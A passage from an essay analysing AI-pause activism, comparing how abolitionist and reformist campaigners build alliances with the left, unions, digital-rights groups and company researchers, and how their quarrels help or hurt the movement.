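Other speakers objected to hospitals replacing staff with AI, to surveillance and to the damage AI does to the climate. Police led away a demonstrator in a Greenpeace T-shirt who had sat down at the entrance. Organisers later quoted one of those arrested as demanding a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout when the bubble burst.

Coxon told reporters in San Francisco, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest," but the New York crowd chanted that the listing had to go. Coxon expects AI to work so well that people lose control of it, perhaps by 2027, while Inniss expects it to disappoint investors. If Inniss is right and investors stop funding AI, the danger Coxon fears will recede for a while.

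Both could still support the same policies for now. A freeze would address both complaints, and refusing to bail out AI companies after a crash would slow development, as Coxon wants. They would disagree about what should end the freeze. Proof that a model was under control would do little to reassure someone worried about pensions or power stations, and a company with clean energy and no military contracts could still build superintelligence.

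### What partners bring and cost

Abolitionists can find allies on the left who already know how to organise, including elected politicians. Aber Kawas, a democratic socialist who had just won a seat in the New York State Senate, spoke at the Nasdaq protest and called AI companies among the biggest enemies of her movement. More Americans worry about hacking and jobs than about extinction, so these allies can also reach people who are unmoved by MIRI's argument.

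Allying with the left could make a halt a left-wing cause. Africanews reports that Democrats will lead Congress from January 2027, so left-wing allies will be useful. But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses, which would require many Republicans. The Sanders and Casar bill had majority support among Republican voters in September 2026. That support could shrink if those voters come to associate a pause with the Democratic Socialists of America. FLI's list of signatories protects against this only if people remember it.

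Hendrix's list includes no trade unions, although several speakers talked about jobs. Reformists have had union support at least once, when SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged California's governor to sign SB 1047 in 2024. Unions negotiate contracts, so supporting a bill with definite duties is familiar to them. A permanent ban on general-purpose AI would also end the jobs of members who now work with it.

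Digital-rights groups are harder for either side to recruit. Fight for the Future fears rules that entrench the largest companies, and licensing might do that. Abolitionists avoid this problem, since a halt favours no company that builds frontier models. But the treaties they propose would require governments to track chips and monitor research, which privacy campaigners have good reason to dislike. The title of an essay on Astral Codex Ten defends chip regulation against the charge that it is a "Dystopian Surveillance State".

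People who study the harms AI does now, such as discrimination, have older complaints about the safety community. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes their view that the community took funding and attention from them and helped companies recruit. Some lost their jobs for raising problems at companies that later invested heavily in alignment. One of the paper's suggestions for building trust is to admit that talk of extinction can benefit the companies. Abolitionists can admit this more easily than reformists, who often rely on company staff and may need a company's goodwill for access.

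Reformists attract partners that abolitionists seldom do. Company researchers sign their letters, and officials and lawmakers ask them how to write the rules. These partners bring expertise and access but tend to narrow the agenda. Many company employees signed the July statement on pacing, which did not contain the word "stop". A reformist who asked for a halt would lose the support of many of these employees.

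### Cooperation and quarrels

Reformists and abolitionists work together when there is a demand that both can support. Soares of MIRI signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which asked nothing of Anthropic that would end its business. David Krueger, who grades companies for FLI's index, spoke to reporters at the San Francisco protest. Ban RSI's demand, which is specific enough for a lawmaker to understand, also gave people who want very different futures a reason to protest together.

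Radical and moderate critics have also spent a great deal of effort arguing with each other. Leahy and Alfour accused moderates of lying in 2023, and Bensinger and Alexander argued over similar issues in 2026. That autumn Alexander, Zvi, Irving, Vitalik Buterin and Pace wrote long essays on whether a company should stop alone, although Alexander and several of his critics would welcome a global pause. No frontier company had offered to stop alone or asked for advice on whether it should.

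Some of the effort was useful. The argument led to Irving's proposal for a pause that a company could reverse, which answered many of Alexander's objections. The essays also gave researchers who were deciding whether to quit a lab better reasons for staying and for leaving.

The radical flank studies suggest that public disagreement can help moderates. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more when they openly separate themselves from radicals, and think that differences over tactics matter most. PauseAI's expulsion of Stop AI's founders fits that advice. Alexander's essay fits it less well. He was disputing a plan rather than tactics, and most of the voters and lawmakers who might think better of moderates by comparison will never read the essay.

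The debate also left out possible allies. Buterin complained that Bay Area thinkers had begun to reason on behalf of a small coalition, and few people arguing over whether to stop alone asked what unions, climate groups or conservative churches would accept. IBTimes UK described the New York demonstrators as "separate protesters", and neither its report nor Hendrix's mentions any coordination between the two cities. Yet Ban RSI and the New York groups targeted the same company on the same day, and both wanted governments to restrain it. A shared statement on bailouts would have required very little of either side.
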